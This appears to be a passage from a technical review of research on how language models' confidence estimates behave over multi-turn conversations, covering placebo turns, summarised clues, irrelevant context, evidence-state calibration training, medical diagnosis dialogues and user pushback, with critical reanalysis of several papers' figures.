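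A fall in confidence would also be correct if the placebo made the model's answers worse, since language models can be distracted in ways that an ideal reasoner can't. The published results for this test don't include accuracy. But if Llama 3.1 70B's confidence was calibrated before the placebo, the model would have had to lose about four fifths of its right answers because of one question about roads to justify the fall.

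A drop in confidence after a placebo can happen to improve an overconfident model's calibration. Qwen2.5 7B's P(Sufficient) on GUESS fell from 0.414 to 0.200 after a placebo, which brought it closer to the model's overall accuracy of 0.13. But adding pointless questions is a poor way to calibrate a system, and a system that commits to an answer above a fixed confidence could go back to asking questions after any exchange that adds no information.

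One possible cause is that the model judges sufficiency mainly from the latest exchange, which in this test was always the placebo. Researchers could check this by moving the placebo to the start of the conversation. They could also keep the scored answer fixed, so that a change of answer couldn't affect the result.

### Giving the same clues in one message

The second approach keeps the information and removes the turns. Zhang, Yang and colleagues had a language model summarize the clues so far in a sentence or two, without adding anything or dropping key details. They then compared each model's answers and confidence after the full conversation with those after the summary.

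Accuracy changed by less than one percentage point on average, and the largest example in the paper is a rise from 25.0% to 27.2% for Llama 3.1 8B on 20Q. Confidence often changed much more, as these examples show.

| Model and game | Method | Full conversation | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, 20Q | P(Sufficient) | 0.63 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, 20Q | P(Sufficient) | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GUESS | P(True) | 0.81 | 0.52 |
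| Llama 3.1 8B, GUESS | Verbalized, immediate | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, GUESS | Verbalized, immediate | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 20Q | Self-consistency | 0.43 | 0.49 |

The researchers suggest that P(Sufficient) falls because the summary removes the turn structure, which the method uses to judge whether the evidence is enough. If so, this is a problem for their claim that P(Sufficient) follows evidence and not length. Qwen2.5 7B had nearly the same information in both formats, yet its P(Sufficient) was almost five times as high with a series of questions and answers as with a summary. Lost details probably don't explain the difference, because accuracy would have fallen too. But a summary changes the length, wording and question format at once, so the experiment can't show which of them matters.

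The preprint's appendix reports that summaries make P(Sufficient) worse calibrated for smaller models and better calibrated for larger ones. This pattern probably appears because the two Llama models' labels seem to be swapped, which also makes the appendix conflict with the main table.

The P(True) figures suggest the same error. Llama 3.1 8B's average P(True) on GUESS was 0.807 with the full conversation and 0.516 with the summary. When a model is overconfident throughout, InfoECE is roughly its average confidence minus its accuracy. The appendix lists InfoECE values of 0.661 and 0.369 under the 70B model's name. Subtracting these from the 8B model's confidences leaves 0.146 and 0.147, which matches the 8B model's accuracy of about 0.15, not the 70B model's 0.19.

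| Label in the appendix | Probable model | InfoECE on 20Q, full → summary | InfoECE on GUESS, full → summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | 0.07 → 0.25 | 0.04 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 → 0.10 | 0.35 → 0.06 |

With the labels corrected, summaries help the smaller Llama model and hurt the larger one, which is the opposite of the stated pattern. They also help Qwen2.5 72B on GUESS, where InfoECE falls from 0.28 to 0.03, so model size doesn't explain the results in either direction. A simpler explanation is that summaries lower P(Sufficient). This helps models that were far too confident but hurts Llama 3.1 70B, whose average confidence on 20Q was already close to its accuracy.

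### Why the models did not get lost

The stable accuracy is surprising given an earlier and much larger experiment. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban and Hayashi, 2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of generation task, giving the complete instruction in one message or spreading the same requirements over several turns. Performance was 39% lower on average in the multi-turn version. The models became somewhat less able to do the tasks, but most of the decline was in their reliability. When a model made a mistake early on, it did not recover.

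Zhang, Yang and colleagues suggest that they didn't see this effect because their games involve no complicated arithmetic. A more important reason is probably that the tested model reads a finished list of questions and answers that doesn't include its own earlier guesses. If it would have guessed Tokyo after the first clue, that guess isn't in the prompt when it reads the fourth. The model therefore can't rely too heavily on an early wrong guess, the behavior that Laban and Hayashi think causes the effect.

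Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, that the models can still do the tasks but misunderstand what the user wants. They report that a method for correcting this misunderstanding recovers much of the lost performance. Their explanation would also account for the result in the guessing games, where the user's intention is clear from the first message and only the facts are missing.

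Real conversations often keep the model's own replies in the context, but the guessing games leave them out. If those replies reduce accuracy, a calibrated model should be less confident after a long exchange than after one message with the same content. A difference in confidence between the two formats therefore isn't necessarily a fault, though it is in the guessing games because accuracy there stayed the same.

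### Unrelated text before a maths problem

In the placebo test, a model may change its answer after the placebo, and then the two confidences concern different answers. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026) avoided this weakness in *Reasoning Shift* by keeping the model's reasoning fixed and changing only the text before the problem.

They had Qwen3-32B, an open-weight reasoning model, work through maths problems from the MATH-500 benchmark. They cut the last 64 tokens from its written reasoning and inserted a request to rate how likely its answer was to be correct, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". They then repeated the request with the same reasoning placed after 128 tokens of Shakespeare's plays, 16,000 tokens of the plays, or an exchange about an unrelated problem. The table shows how often the model chose the highest rating.

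| Where the model wrote the reasoning | Rated with the problem alone | After 128 tokens of Shakespeare | After 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare | After an unrelated problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the problem alone | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% | 78.4% |
| After Shakespeare | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% | 64.4% |
| After an unrelated problem | 46.8% | 55.5% | 86.7% | 70.5% |

In every row, the unrelated text raised the ratings, and more Shakespeare raised them further. Within each column, where the rating context was the same, the model gave lower ratings to reasoning it had written after unrelated text. That reasoning was also shorter, and most of the reduction came after the model had found its first candidate answer, when it would normally check its work. Yet with 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare still in its context, the model gave this shorter reasoning the top rating 85.4% of the time, compared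 with 62.0% for the longer reasoning rated with the problem alone.

The model's higher ratings came with a change in behaviour. When Rodionov and colleagues let it continue from nearly finished reasoning, it stopped within the next 64 tokens 21% of the time with the problem alone and 46% of the time after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare. It also wrote "wait" and "alternatively" less often after the Shakespeare. The model still understood the task, and where its reasoning mentioned the plays, it dismissed them as irrelevant.

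The model nearly always chose one of the two highest ratings, which stand for 0.8–0.9 and 0.9–1.0. If we take the middle of each range, the rise in the share of highest ratings from 62.0% to 90.4% increases average confidence only from about 0.91 to 0.94. When asked for a number from 0 to 99 instead, the model usually chose 98 or 99. The share of 99s rose from 85.9% to 90.4%, a statistically clear difference but a tiny change in confidence. When the model judged only the first half of the reasoning, it also chose the highest verbal rating more often after 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare (57.8%) than with the problem alone (38.0%).

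These results don't contradict the placebo test, in which average verbalized confidence fell slightly or stayed level. That test used older models and added a single pointless question, a much smaller change than adding thousands of words of drama. In Tran's experiment with Qwen2.5 7B, verbalized confidence fell as the user kept talking, which is further evidence that longer conversations don't always affect confidence in the same way.

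Qwen3-32B's rising ratings would be most worrying if its accuracy fell at the same time. Rodionov and colleagues did find that accuracy fell, but in five other models and on harder problems. After 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare, accuracy on olympiad-level maths fell by 2.5 points for Gemini 3 Flash and by up to 9.8 points for the other models, with gpt-oss-120b falling the most. They didn't check Qwen3-32B's ratings against its answers, and on MATH-500 the higher ratings may even have been more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model in the same paper solved about 95% of the MATH-500 problems, so "Almost certain" is probably the right rating for most of them. But a rating that depends on how much Shakespeare comes before the problem will be too high on some harder set of problems.

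## Experiments that vary which evidence is available

When clues arrive in a fixed order, it's hard to tell whether a model's confidence depends on how much evidence it has or on what the evidence says. At turn 6 of the city game, the model has more clues than at turn 5, including a new one about a botanical garden. Researchers can separate amount from content by asking the same question with different subsets of the evidence. Three pieces of evidence give eight subsets, three of which contain exactly two pieces. If a model is equally confident with each of those three but much more accurate with one of them, its confidence is following the amount of evidence.

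In October 2026, Li and colleagues at Northwestern University and the Mayo Clinic ran an experiment that varied which evidence a model saw. They call each combination of a question and the evidence shown an *evidence state*. One question asks whom the first convert to Southeast Asia's most common religion appointed as arbitrator. One Wikipedia paragraph identifies the religion as Islam, a second identifies the convert as Ali, and a third names the arbitrator, Abu Musa Ashaari. The model might see none of these paragraphs, only the first, any two, or all three.

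### What the confidence should match

Li and colleagues measure confidence before the model answers. They ask the model whether it has enough information to answer correctly, with A meaning "answer now" and S meaning "seek more information". The confidence is the probability of A divided by the sum of the probabilities of A and S.

They compare this number with the model's *success probability*, the chance that an answer it gives from that evidence state will be correct. They estimate it by sampling ten answers and taking the fraction that are correct. If the correct city is Bogor and the model answers Bogor six times and Bandung four times, the estimate is 0.6. The same success probability applies to every answer from that state. It can differ between models, since one may already know a fact that another has to read.

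*Evidence-state calibration* has two criteria. The first is ordinary calibration: among states with confidence *c*, the average success probability should be *c*. The second, *evidence sensitivity*, concerns two states *s* and *t* of the same question:

$$c_t - c_s \approx p_t - p_s$$

where *p* is the success probability. If a new paragraph raises the chance of success by 0.3, confidence should also rise by about 0.3.

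A case from the paper shows why calibration alone isn't enough. A two-day-old boy is vomiting bile, has a swollen abdomen and has not passed his first stool. The diagnosis is Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells. An X-ray suggests a blockage, but only a biopsy can confirm the cause. The table gives the success rate of Qwen3.5-9B, an open-weight model, and its confidence before and after Li and colleagues trained it with their method, SuffiCE.

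| Evidence shown | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History, physical examination | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| History, X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray, biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| All four | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The average success rate over the five states is 0.60, so a model that reported 0.60 confidence for every state would be calibrated on this case. But its confidence would not help in deciding whether to order the biopsy.

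Li and colleagues prove that the squared error splits into two parts that separate these failures. For one question with *m* states,

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_s (c_s-p_s)^2 = (\bar c-\bar p)^2 + \frac{1}{2m^2}\sum_{s,t}\big[(c_t-c_s)-(p_t-p_s)\big]^2$$

where the bars denote averages over the question's states. To see why, let *e* = *c* − *p* be the error in each state. The average of *e*² equals the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors. The variance equals half the average squared difference between pairs of errors, and each such difference is the term in square brackets. The table applies the formula to the infant's case, using the success rates from ten samples as if they were exact.

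| Confidence | Error in the average | Error in the changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.151 | 0.104 | 0.255 |
| Always 0.60 | 0 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| After training | 0.007 | 0.015 | 0.022 |

A model that always reports the same confidence has the same error in its confidence changes whichever value it reports. A model whose confidence is always 0.2 too high has no error in these changes, even though it isn't calibrated.

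Meeting both criteria doesn't guarantee a small error. Suppose one question has a success probability of 0.4 whatever the evidence, another has 0.6, and the model reports 0.5 for both. The model is calibrated, and its confidence changes exactly as success does, because neither changes with the evidence. But its confidence doesn't distinguish the harder question from the easier one. Only the total squared error covers every failure, and SuffiCE trains the model to reduce it.

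### Why this is better than monotonicity

Unlike monotonicity, evidence sensitivity allows confidence to rise, stay level or fall, depending on how the evidence changes the chance of success. It also specifies the size of the change. If the evidence about the infant arrives in the order history, X-ray, biopsy, confidence goes 0.96, 0.99, 1.00 before training and 0.50, 0.51, 0.97 after it. Kendall's tau is 1 for both sequences, even though the untrained model was already almost certain when it was usually wrong.

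If a misleading document made a model less accurate, a fall in confidence would count as correct. Unchanged confidence after a true but useless paragraph would also count as correct, although tau would penalise it as a tie.

Evidence sensitivity also has a weakness, because success depends on the true answer, which the model can't see. In the earlier game, answer A has probability 0.7, B, C and D have 0.1 each, and a clue reveals whether the answer is A. The ideal reasoner guesses A before the clue. If the truth is B, that guess has no chance of success. After the clue rules out A, the reasoner picks one of the other three at random, so its chance of success rises from 0 to 0.33, yet its confidence correctly falls from 0.70 to 0.33. If the truth is A, its confidence rises from 0.70 to 1 while its chance of success stays at 1.

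Li and colleagues score evidence sensitivity with the *change correlation*, the correlation between changes in confidence and changes in success when a question gains evidence. Over many such games, the ideal reasoner's change correlation would be −1, the worst possible value, even though its confidence and success both rise from 0.70 to 0.80 on average. Squared error is a safer measure, at 0.105 for the ideal reasoner and 0.152 for a model that reports 0.70 before every clue and 0.80 after it.

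This should matter little when a model almost always fails without the decisive paragraph. It matters more in diagnosis, where early symptoms can favour a common disease that the patient does not have.

### How SuffiCE trains the model

The method has four steps:

1. The researchers build several evidence states for each question. They don't tell the model which state it is in.
2. A frozen copy of the model answers each state ten times, with some randomness, and the researchers record the share of right answers.
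3. They show the state to a second copy with the answer-or-seek prompt and read off the probability of A.
4. They adjust a small set of added weights in the second copy to bring that probability closer to the recorded share.

The training loss for a state with success rate *p* and confidence *c* is

$$\mathcal{L} = -p\log c-(1-p)\log(1-c)$$

which is smallest when *c* = *p*. If four of ten answers were right, a confidence of 0.9 gives a loss of 1.42 (with natural logarithms) and a confidence of 0.4 gives 0.67. The recorded share is noisy, but it is right on average, so the expected loss is still lowest at the true success probability.

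The prompt resembles the one for P(Sufficient), but the training target is correctness. This avoids the earlier conflict, in which a perfect measure of whether the clues were sufficient would have scored badly on calibration.

### Results on diagnosis and multi-step questions

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3.5-4B, Qwen3.5-9B, Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6, which comes from a different developer. They used three datasets:

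- *MIMIC* contains real emergency admissions. The model chooses among appendicitis, cholecystitis, diverticulitis and pancreatitis.
- *MedQA* contains cases derived from US medical licensing questions. The model names the diagnosis in its own words.
- *MuSiQue* contains questions that require several facts from Wikipedia. The researchers used those with three steps.

The test sets had 60, 63 and 80 problems, with four to eight evidence states per problem. Qwen3.5-9B had average success rates of 0.81 on MIMIC, 0.50 on MedQA and 0.25 on MuSiQue, so the tests cover both easy and hard conditions.

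Each cell in the table gives the Brier score (lower is better) before training, after *Platt scaling*, and after SuffiCE. Platt scaling corrects the original confidences by fitting two numbers that stretch and shift them without changing their order. These scores are lower than ordinary Brier scores because they compare confidence with a success rate over ten answers instead of a single right or wrong outcome.

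| Model | MIMIC | MedQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.143 / 0.097 / 0.085 | 0.132 / 0.108 / 0.103 | 0.122 / 0.097 / 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.124 / 0.110 / 0.098 | 0.268 / 0.134 / 0.107 | 0.197 / 0.099 / 0.078 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.127 / 0.099 / 0.080 | 0.143 / 0.126 / 0.091 | 0.182 / 0.123 / 0.092 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.219 / 0.124 / 0.105 | 0.223 / 0.150 / 0.141 | 0.184 / 0.142 / 0.134 |

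SuffiCE has the lowest score in all twelve comparisons. But Platt scaling achieves about three quarters of SuffiCE's improvement on average, so much of the original error was in the general level of confidence. On every dataset, Qwen3.5-9B was overconfident, while Qwen3.8-27B and Kimi K2.6 were underconfident.

Platt scaling can't put states in a better order. SuffiCE raised AUROC, which measures this ordering, by up to 0.16, with the largest gain for Kimi K2.6 on MIMIC. On MuSiQue, it raised the change correlation from 0.27–0.43 before training to 0.61–0.72 after.

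After SuffiCE, the models still fall short of the evidence-sensitivity criterion. Between two states of the same question, the change in confidence differed from the change in success by 0.18 to 0.29 on average, depending on the model and dataset. Part of that difference comes from sampling only ten answers per state.

To test whether the model needs to see incomplete evidence during training, Li and colleagues trained another copy of Qwen3.5-9B only on questions with all their evidence, for the same number of steps. This copy learned something about which questions were hard, but its change correlation on MuSiQue was 0.53, compared with 0.67 for SuffiCE.

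A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on Kimi K2.6's success rates predicted them at least as accurately as Kimi K2.6 did after the same training. Predicting success rates may therefore be closer to judging how hard a question is with the given evidence, and it doesn't seem to require a model to have special access to its own knowledge.

In the other test, Qwen3.5-9B was trained on one medical dataset and tested on another. Training improved the ranking of states on the other dataset, but the general level of confidence didn't carry over. The copy trained on MedQA was too cautious on MIMIC, where its Brier score was 0.167, worse than the untrained model's 0.124. A hospital that set a fixed confidence threshold would therefore need local data to check it.

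In all of these tests, the researchers selected the evidence and switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning. The results may differ in a live consultation or with a model that reasons before answering.

### The same amount of evidence with different content

The MuSiQue questions allow the cleanest test of the effect of content. Each prompt contains either the question alone or the question with three paragraphs. When fewer than three paragraphs are useful, the researchers add related but unhelpful ones, so the prompt's length doesn't indicate how many are useful. The figures below appear to come from Qwen3.5-9B, which Li and colleagues used for most of their detailed analysis.

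In questions like the one about the arbitrator, each step depends on the one before. With the first two useful paragraphs, the model's success rate was 0.06, but its confidence before training was 0.71. It was about as confident with either of the other two pairs, which both included the final paragraph and led to far more right answers. After training, its confidence was 0.16 with the first two paragraphs and much higher with the other pairs.

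The trained model's success and confidence were both high when it saw a pair of paragraphs that included the final one, even though such a pair lacks one link of the chain of reasoning. This suggests a simpler explanation than Li and colleagues' conclusion that the model judges whether the chain is complete. The model may just have learned to check whether a paragraph contains something that fits the question, such as a person appointing an arbitrator. That check helps predict success but doesn't require following all three steps.

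Two indirectly worded questions show how erratic the untrained confidence could be. One asks when the party that Alaska usually supports took control of the Senate, and the other asks when the Dutch reached New Zealand. Each has two background paragraphs and a third that gives the date.

| Question and evidence | Success rate | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senate, no evidence | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
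| Senate, both background paragraphs | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Senate, all three | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| New Zealand, no evidence | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| New Zealand, both background paragraphs | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| New Zealand, all three | 0.30 | 0.96 | 0.34 |

On the Senate question, untrained confidence moved in the wrong direction twice, rising to 0.50 when the model had no successes and then falling to 0.11 when the decisive paragraph arrived. Complete evidence doesn't ensure a right answer. On the New Zealand question, the model had all three paragraphs and still failed seven times in ten.

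### When partial evidence misleads

The model's one correct answer on the Senate question without evidence fits a wider pattern. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) assessed whether the supplied documents were enough to infer the answer separately from whether the model answered correctly, wrongly or not at all. Models often answered correctly from insufficient documents, because they could draw on what they had learned in training. A label of "insufficient" therefore can't replace an estimate of how likely the model is to answer correctly.

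Models also give wrong answers to incomplete questions with little warning. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models gave 471 answers to questions that left out what they referred to. Of these answers, 52.0% were wrong, and only 27 of the 471 first stated an assumption or noted the missing context. Some hedging appeared in 27.3% of the wrong answers to these questions and 22.3% of the wrong answers to complete questions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

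*Anchored Confabulation* (Lathkar, 2026) reports that models give confident wrong answers more often when they have one confirmed intermediate fact than when they have no evidence, and that further facts then reduce the rate. The paper proposes that the first fact commits the model to a line of reasoning, which the model then completes from memory.

The main experiment used 160 three-step questions from MuSiQue. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered them using passages from an ordinary text search, and Lathkar added zero to three correct intermediate facts to the prompt. A program estimated confidence from the wording of each answer, counting hedges and named entities. Lathkar had already identified the questions that a different system, which searches a network of linked facts, answered better.

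The reported score is the chance that an answer sounds more confident on a question where the other system was better than on one where it wasn't. A score of 0.5 means no relationship. The score was 0.613 with no added facts, 0.656 with one, 0.595 with two and 0.536 with three.

The score compares two groups of questions and doesn't measure the rate of confident wrong answers. Most answers in both groups may well have been wrong, since the ordinary search system scored only 0.083 out of 1 on MuSiQue for overlap with the right answer. The groups also stayed the same when the added facts changed the answers, so the fall to 0.536 could also mean that the old grouping was only weakly related to the new answers.

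The rise from 0.613 to 0.656 is also small. With 160 questions, each score has a standard error of about 0.04, roughly the size of the rise. Lathkar tests whether the scores differ from 0.5, not whether they differ from each other. The uncertainty in the difference could be smaller because both scores use the same questions, but checking this would require a direct test of the difference.

Other results are mixed. The score didn't rise after one fact on two-step questions (0.682 to 0.676) or four-step questions (0.672 to 0.649), though the abstract describes a weaker spike on four-step questions. On three-step questions, Llama 3.1 8B showed no rise after one fact, and Claude Haiku 4.5 scored highest after two facts. With GPT-4o, repeated answers agreed slightly more after one fact on the questions where the other system was better, but the change was not statistically significant (p = 0.069).

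Lathkar also told GPT-4o to express uncertainty about the missing facts, and its score fell by 0.026, from 0.564 to 0.538. Lathkar reports the drop as 0.118, but that figure compares GPT-4o under the new instruction with Claude Sonnet under the old one.

Lathkar's explanation is plausible and fits individual cases in Li and colleagues' results, such as the jump to 0.98 on the New Zealand question. In those cases, confidence rose without any gain in success. Establishing the stronger claim would require counting confident wrong answers at each amount of evidence.

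### Confidence during a medical consultation

A patient's symptoms emerge over a conversation, so a system's early confidence could affect whether it asks about the rest. To study this, Ren, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs*, gave models 1%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of each patient's information. The lowest level was a single exchange or sentence. Unlike Li and colleagues, they added information in only one order, so their benchmark doesn't separate the effect of the amount of information from the effect of its content.

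It contains 583 cases from three datasets: DDXPlus, a collection of synthetic patients; MediTOD, a set of doctor-patient dialogues; and MedQA. Each model had to name a diagnosis without being shown any options. The researchers applied 27 confidence methods to Llama 3.1. Ten used token probabilities, 13 used agreement between repeated answers, and four asked the model to assess itself. They could apply only 11 of the methods to GPT-4.1, because the rest need access to the model's internals.

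For both models, accuracy rose roughly linearly as information grew. The table shows how closely average confidence rose with it for some of the methods, measured by Pearson correlation, where 1 means a perfect linear relationship.

| Model and method | DDXPlus | MediTOD | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, verbalized | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| GPT-4.1, self-consistency | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1, verbalized | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
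| Llama 3.1, self-consistency | 0.56 | 0.29 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1, average token probability | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.1, P(True) | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

Verbalized confidence followed accuracy most consistently, but these correlations don't measure calibration. If confidence rose from 0.90 to 0.95 while accuracy rose from 0.10 to 0.60, both in equal steps, the correlation would be 1 even though the model was overconfident by 0.58 on average. The reported significance levels are consistent with correlations computed over only six points, one for each amount of information. With so few points, a correlation below about 0.81 would not be significant at the 5% level, so some of the apparent differences between methods may be due to chance.

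Ren and colleagues give examples of how the other methods can fail. One model wrongly diagnosed "Anticholinergic Toxicity", which is five tokens long. It gave the first token a low probability, but the other four were then almost certain, which raised the average probability to 0.754. For self-consistency, they describe a patient who mentions only a fever. A model may answer "flu" every time because flu is common in its training data.

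The paper's own method, *MedConf*, checks the diagnosis against medical literature. The model proposes a diagnosis and retrieves 15 passages about it. It uses them to list the expected symptoms, marked by importance, and labels each symptom as supported by what the patient has said, contradicted by it, or missing from it. It then turns the list into a confidence score from 0 to 100. For a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever, a diagnosis of appendicitis scores 30 because several important symptoms haven't come up.

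MedConf had the highest AUROC in all six combinations of model and dataset, ranging from 0.67 to 0.80. Its correlations were also high, though an existing method did better in two of the six. Ren and colleagues describe the scores as better calibrated, but neither AUROC nor correlation measures calibration. For Llama 3.1 on DDXPlus, the paper gives MedConf an AUROC of 0.722 in the main comparison but 0.772 in the test of MedConf's components. If the lower figure is right, each component contributes less than the paper reports.

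MedConf was more stable than Llama 3.1's verbalized confidence when the dialogue grew without adding information. The researchers appended reworded copies of one or two earlier exchanges and measured how much the score for each case varied relative to its average. The variation was 12% for MedConf and 48% for verbalized confidence. So although verbalized confidence followed accuracy well on average, it could still change a lot for an individual patient who only repeated something.

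### Deciding whether to answer or ask

Whether a confidence is good enough depends on what a mistake costs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and waiting earns 0. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score for answering is

$$p-3(1-p)=4p-3$$

which is positive only if *p* is above 0.75. More generally, if a wrong answer loses *L* points, the threshold is *L*/(1+*L*). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that the usual way of grading models encourages guessing. If a wrong answer costs no more than admitting uncertainty, *L* is 0, and any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile.

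The infant's case shows how inflated early confidence can lower a system's score. With only the history, untrained Qwen3.5-9B reported a confidence of 0.96, so a system with a threshold of 0.75 would answer. The true success rate was 0.20, which gives an expected score of −2.2. After SuffiCE, the reported confidence was 0.50, so the system would wait. Once it had the X-ray and biopsy, its confidence would be 0.97, and it would answer and score 1. The expected score from answering with only the history is 3.2 points lower than the score from waiting for the biopsy, before subtracting the cost of the tests.

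Underconfidence also loses points, but fewer than overconfidence. A system loses 1 point if it doesn't answer when it would certainly have been right, and 3 points if it answers when it is certain to be wrong. This is one reason to worry more about overconfidence early in a conversation, when success is usually least likely.

Li and colleagues also report accuracy when the model answers only the questions it is most confident about. The table shows their figures converted into average points per answer.

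| Questions answered | Before training | After SuffiCE |
|---|---|---|
| MIMIC, most confident 50% | +0.60 | +0.82 |
| MedQA, most confident 30% | +0.11 | +0.37 |
| MedQA, most confident 50% | −0.38 | −0.04 |
| MuSiQue, most confident 10% | −0.79 | −0.24 |

Better confidence estimates let the system answer more questions and still gain points, but they don't give it knowledge it lacks. On MuSiQue, even the most confident tenth of its answers after training were correct only 68.9% of the time. Under this scoring rule, the system should have withheld most of them.

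The threshold of 0.75 applies when the alternative to answering is giving up. If the system can ask another question and answer afterwards, waiting may be worth more than 0. Suppose a biopsy deducts 0.2 points from the score and would make the diagnosis certain. Waiting is then worth 0.8 points, so answering now is better only if 4*p* − 3 is above 0.8, or *p* is above 0.95. SuffiCE estimates how likely the current answer is to be right, but choosing well also requires an estimate of how much the next piece of evidence would help.

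Ren and colleagues tested a system that questioned a virtual patient until its confidence passed a threshold, then gave a diagnosis.

| Confidence method | Average utterances | Right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Average token probability | 5.20 | 24% |
| Self-consistency | 18.00 | 30% |
| Verbalized | 25.04 | 36% |
| MedConf | 17.84 | 36% |

Average token probability was too high too early, so the system stopped after about five utterances. MedConf matched the accuracy of verbalized confidence in shorter conversations. The averages and percentages all fit a sample of 50 consultations, so the test seems to have been small. At that size, a difference of 12 percentage points could be due to chance. The results also depend on the threshold, because the four methods' scores aren't directly comparable, and a higher threshold for token probability would have prolonged those consultations.

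Under the +1 and −3 rule, a system that stopped early using token probability would score 0.48 points lower per consultation than one using MedConf. But even at 36% accuracy, the average score is −1.56, so a system using any of the four methods would have scored higher by never giving a diagnosis.

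## Experiments in which the user pushes back

In the experiments so far, no user disagreed with the model. Suppose the model answers "Bogor" and the user replies, "That doesn't sound right to me." The reply contains no fact about the city. Should the model's confidence change?

By Bayes' rule, how much an objection should lower the model's confidence depends on how much more often this user objects to wrong answers than to right ones. An objection from someone who knows the subject is evidence against Bogor, but if the user would object to any answer, the objection is not evidence and confidence in Bogor should stay the same. In most of the experiments below, the researchers objected whether or not the answer was right, though the model couldn't know that.

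Rising confidence is therefore not the goal in these conversations, so monotonicity doesn't apply, but per-turn calibration still does. If the model gives in and switches to Bandung, its confidence should drop to the chance that Bandung is right. If pushback lowers accuracy from 60% to 40% over many conversations, average confidence also has to fall by 20 percentage points.

### Eight ways to challenge an answer

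Zhang, Li and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of short-answer questions: TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (school science) and NQ (questions that people typed into Google). They told the models to answer in no more than four words and then replied to each answer with a challenge chosen at random from eight kinds:

- a question about whether the model is certain;
- an appeal to the user's disappointed trust;
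- a claim that most people would disagree;
- an instruction to reconsider;
- an insult;
- mild disagreement;
- a complaint that the model misread the question;
- a suggestion of a different answer.

Only the last kind gave the model a specific alternative answer. The researchers took this answer from the wrong options in SciQ and had GPT-3.5 write one for the other two datasets.

The table shows the ECE at the first turn, before any challenge, and at the second turn, just after the first challenge. The last column averages the results over the three models and three question sets. The last two rows show the researchers' own methods.

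| Method | Llama 3.1 8B on TriviaQA | Average of nine tests |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence likelihood | 6.4% → 26.4% | 17.3% → 28.1% |
| Sequence likelihood with Platt scaling | 12.9% → 26.4% | 16.1% → 22.6% |
| Self-consistency | 19.8% → 28.1% | 25.6% → 29.3% |
| Verbalized | 22.0% → 41.7% | 29.5% → 40.3% |
| P(True) | 22.9% → 32.5% | 27.6% → 33.9% |
| DCal | 6.6% → 21.3% | 8.5% → 15.2% |
| MTCal | 5.0% → 2.3% | 5.8% → 4.5% |

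For the five existing methods, calibration got worse in 42 of 45 comparisons. Calibration error grew by about 10 percentage points on average for Llama and Qwen, but only 3 for Gemma. Llama changed right answers to wrong ones far more often than the reverse, and its sequence likelihood didn't fall accordingly. In 23.7% of the conversations where this likelihood rose after the challenge, the answer had changed from right to wrong.

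Another result in the paper suggests that much of this damage is avoidable. The researchers also computed the sequence likelihood of later TriviaQA answers as if each were a direct reply to the original question, leaving out the challenge and the first answer. This lowered the error at the second turn from 26.4% to 8.1% for Llama, from 33.4% to 24.7% for Qwen, and from 15.5% to 10.3% for Gemma. For Llama, most of the extra error therefore came from the conversation's effect on the score, probably because a model assigns higher probability to words that already appear in the conversation, whether or not they are right. Anyone who uses sequence likelihood could try scoring answers without the earlier exchange before training anything new.

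### MTCal, DCal and ConfChat

*MTCal* is the small classifier described earlier, which learns from the accuracy of training answers grouped by turn and sequence likelihood. Its designers chose this target because gradient-based training needs a loss that changes smoothly, whereas ECE@T jumps when an answer moves from one group to another. For a conversation with *T* turns, the loss is

$$\frac{(a_1-c_1)^2+(a_2-c_2)^2+\dots+(a_T-c_T)^2}{T}$$

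where *c*ₜ is the classifier's confidence at turn *t* and *a*ₜ is the accuracy of the answer's group. Training minimises the average of this loss over all conversations. Suppose 80% of answers with a likelihood near 0.9 are right at turn 1 and 40% at turn 2. The classifier then learns to report 0.8 for such an answer at the first turn and 0.4 at the second.

*DCal* is the version trained on the pooled error. It would assign 0.6 to all these answers if both turns had the same number of them. Its error was higher at the second turn than at the first in all nine tests. MTCal's error was the lowest of any method at both turns in every test and never exceeded 10%.

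These are large improvements in calibration, but MTCal may not need the activations to achieve them. Its target depends only on the turn and the sequence-likelihood group, so a classifier that learned it perfectly would be equivalent to a small table of the accuracy for each combination. The paper doesn't compare MTCal with such a table. The closest comparison is Platt scaling, which the researchers seem to have fitted once for all turns.

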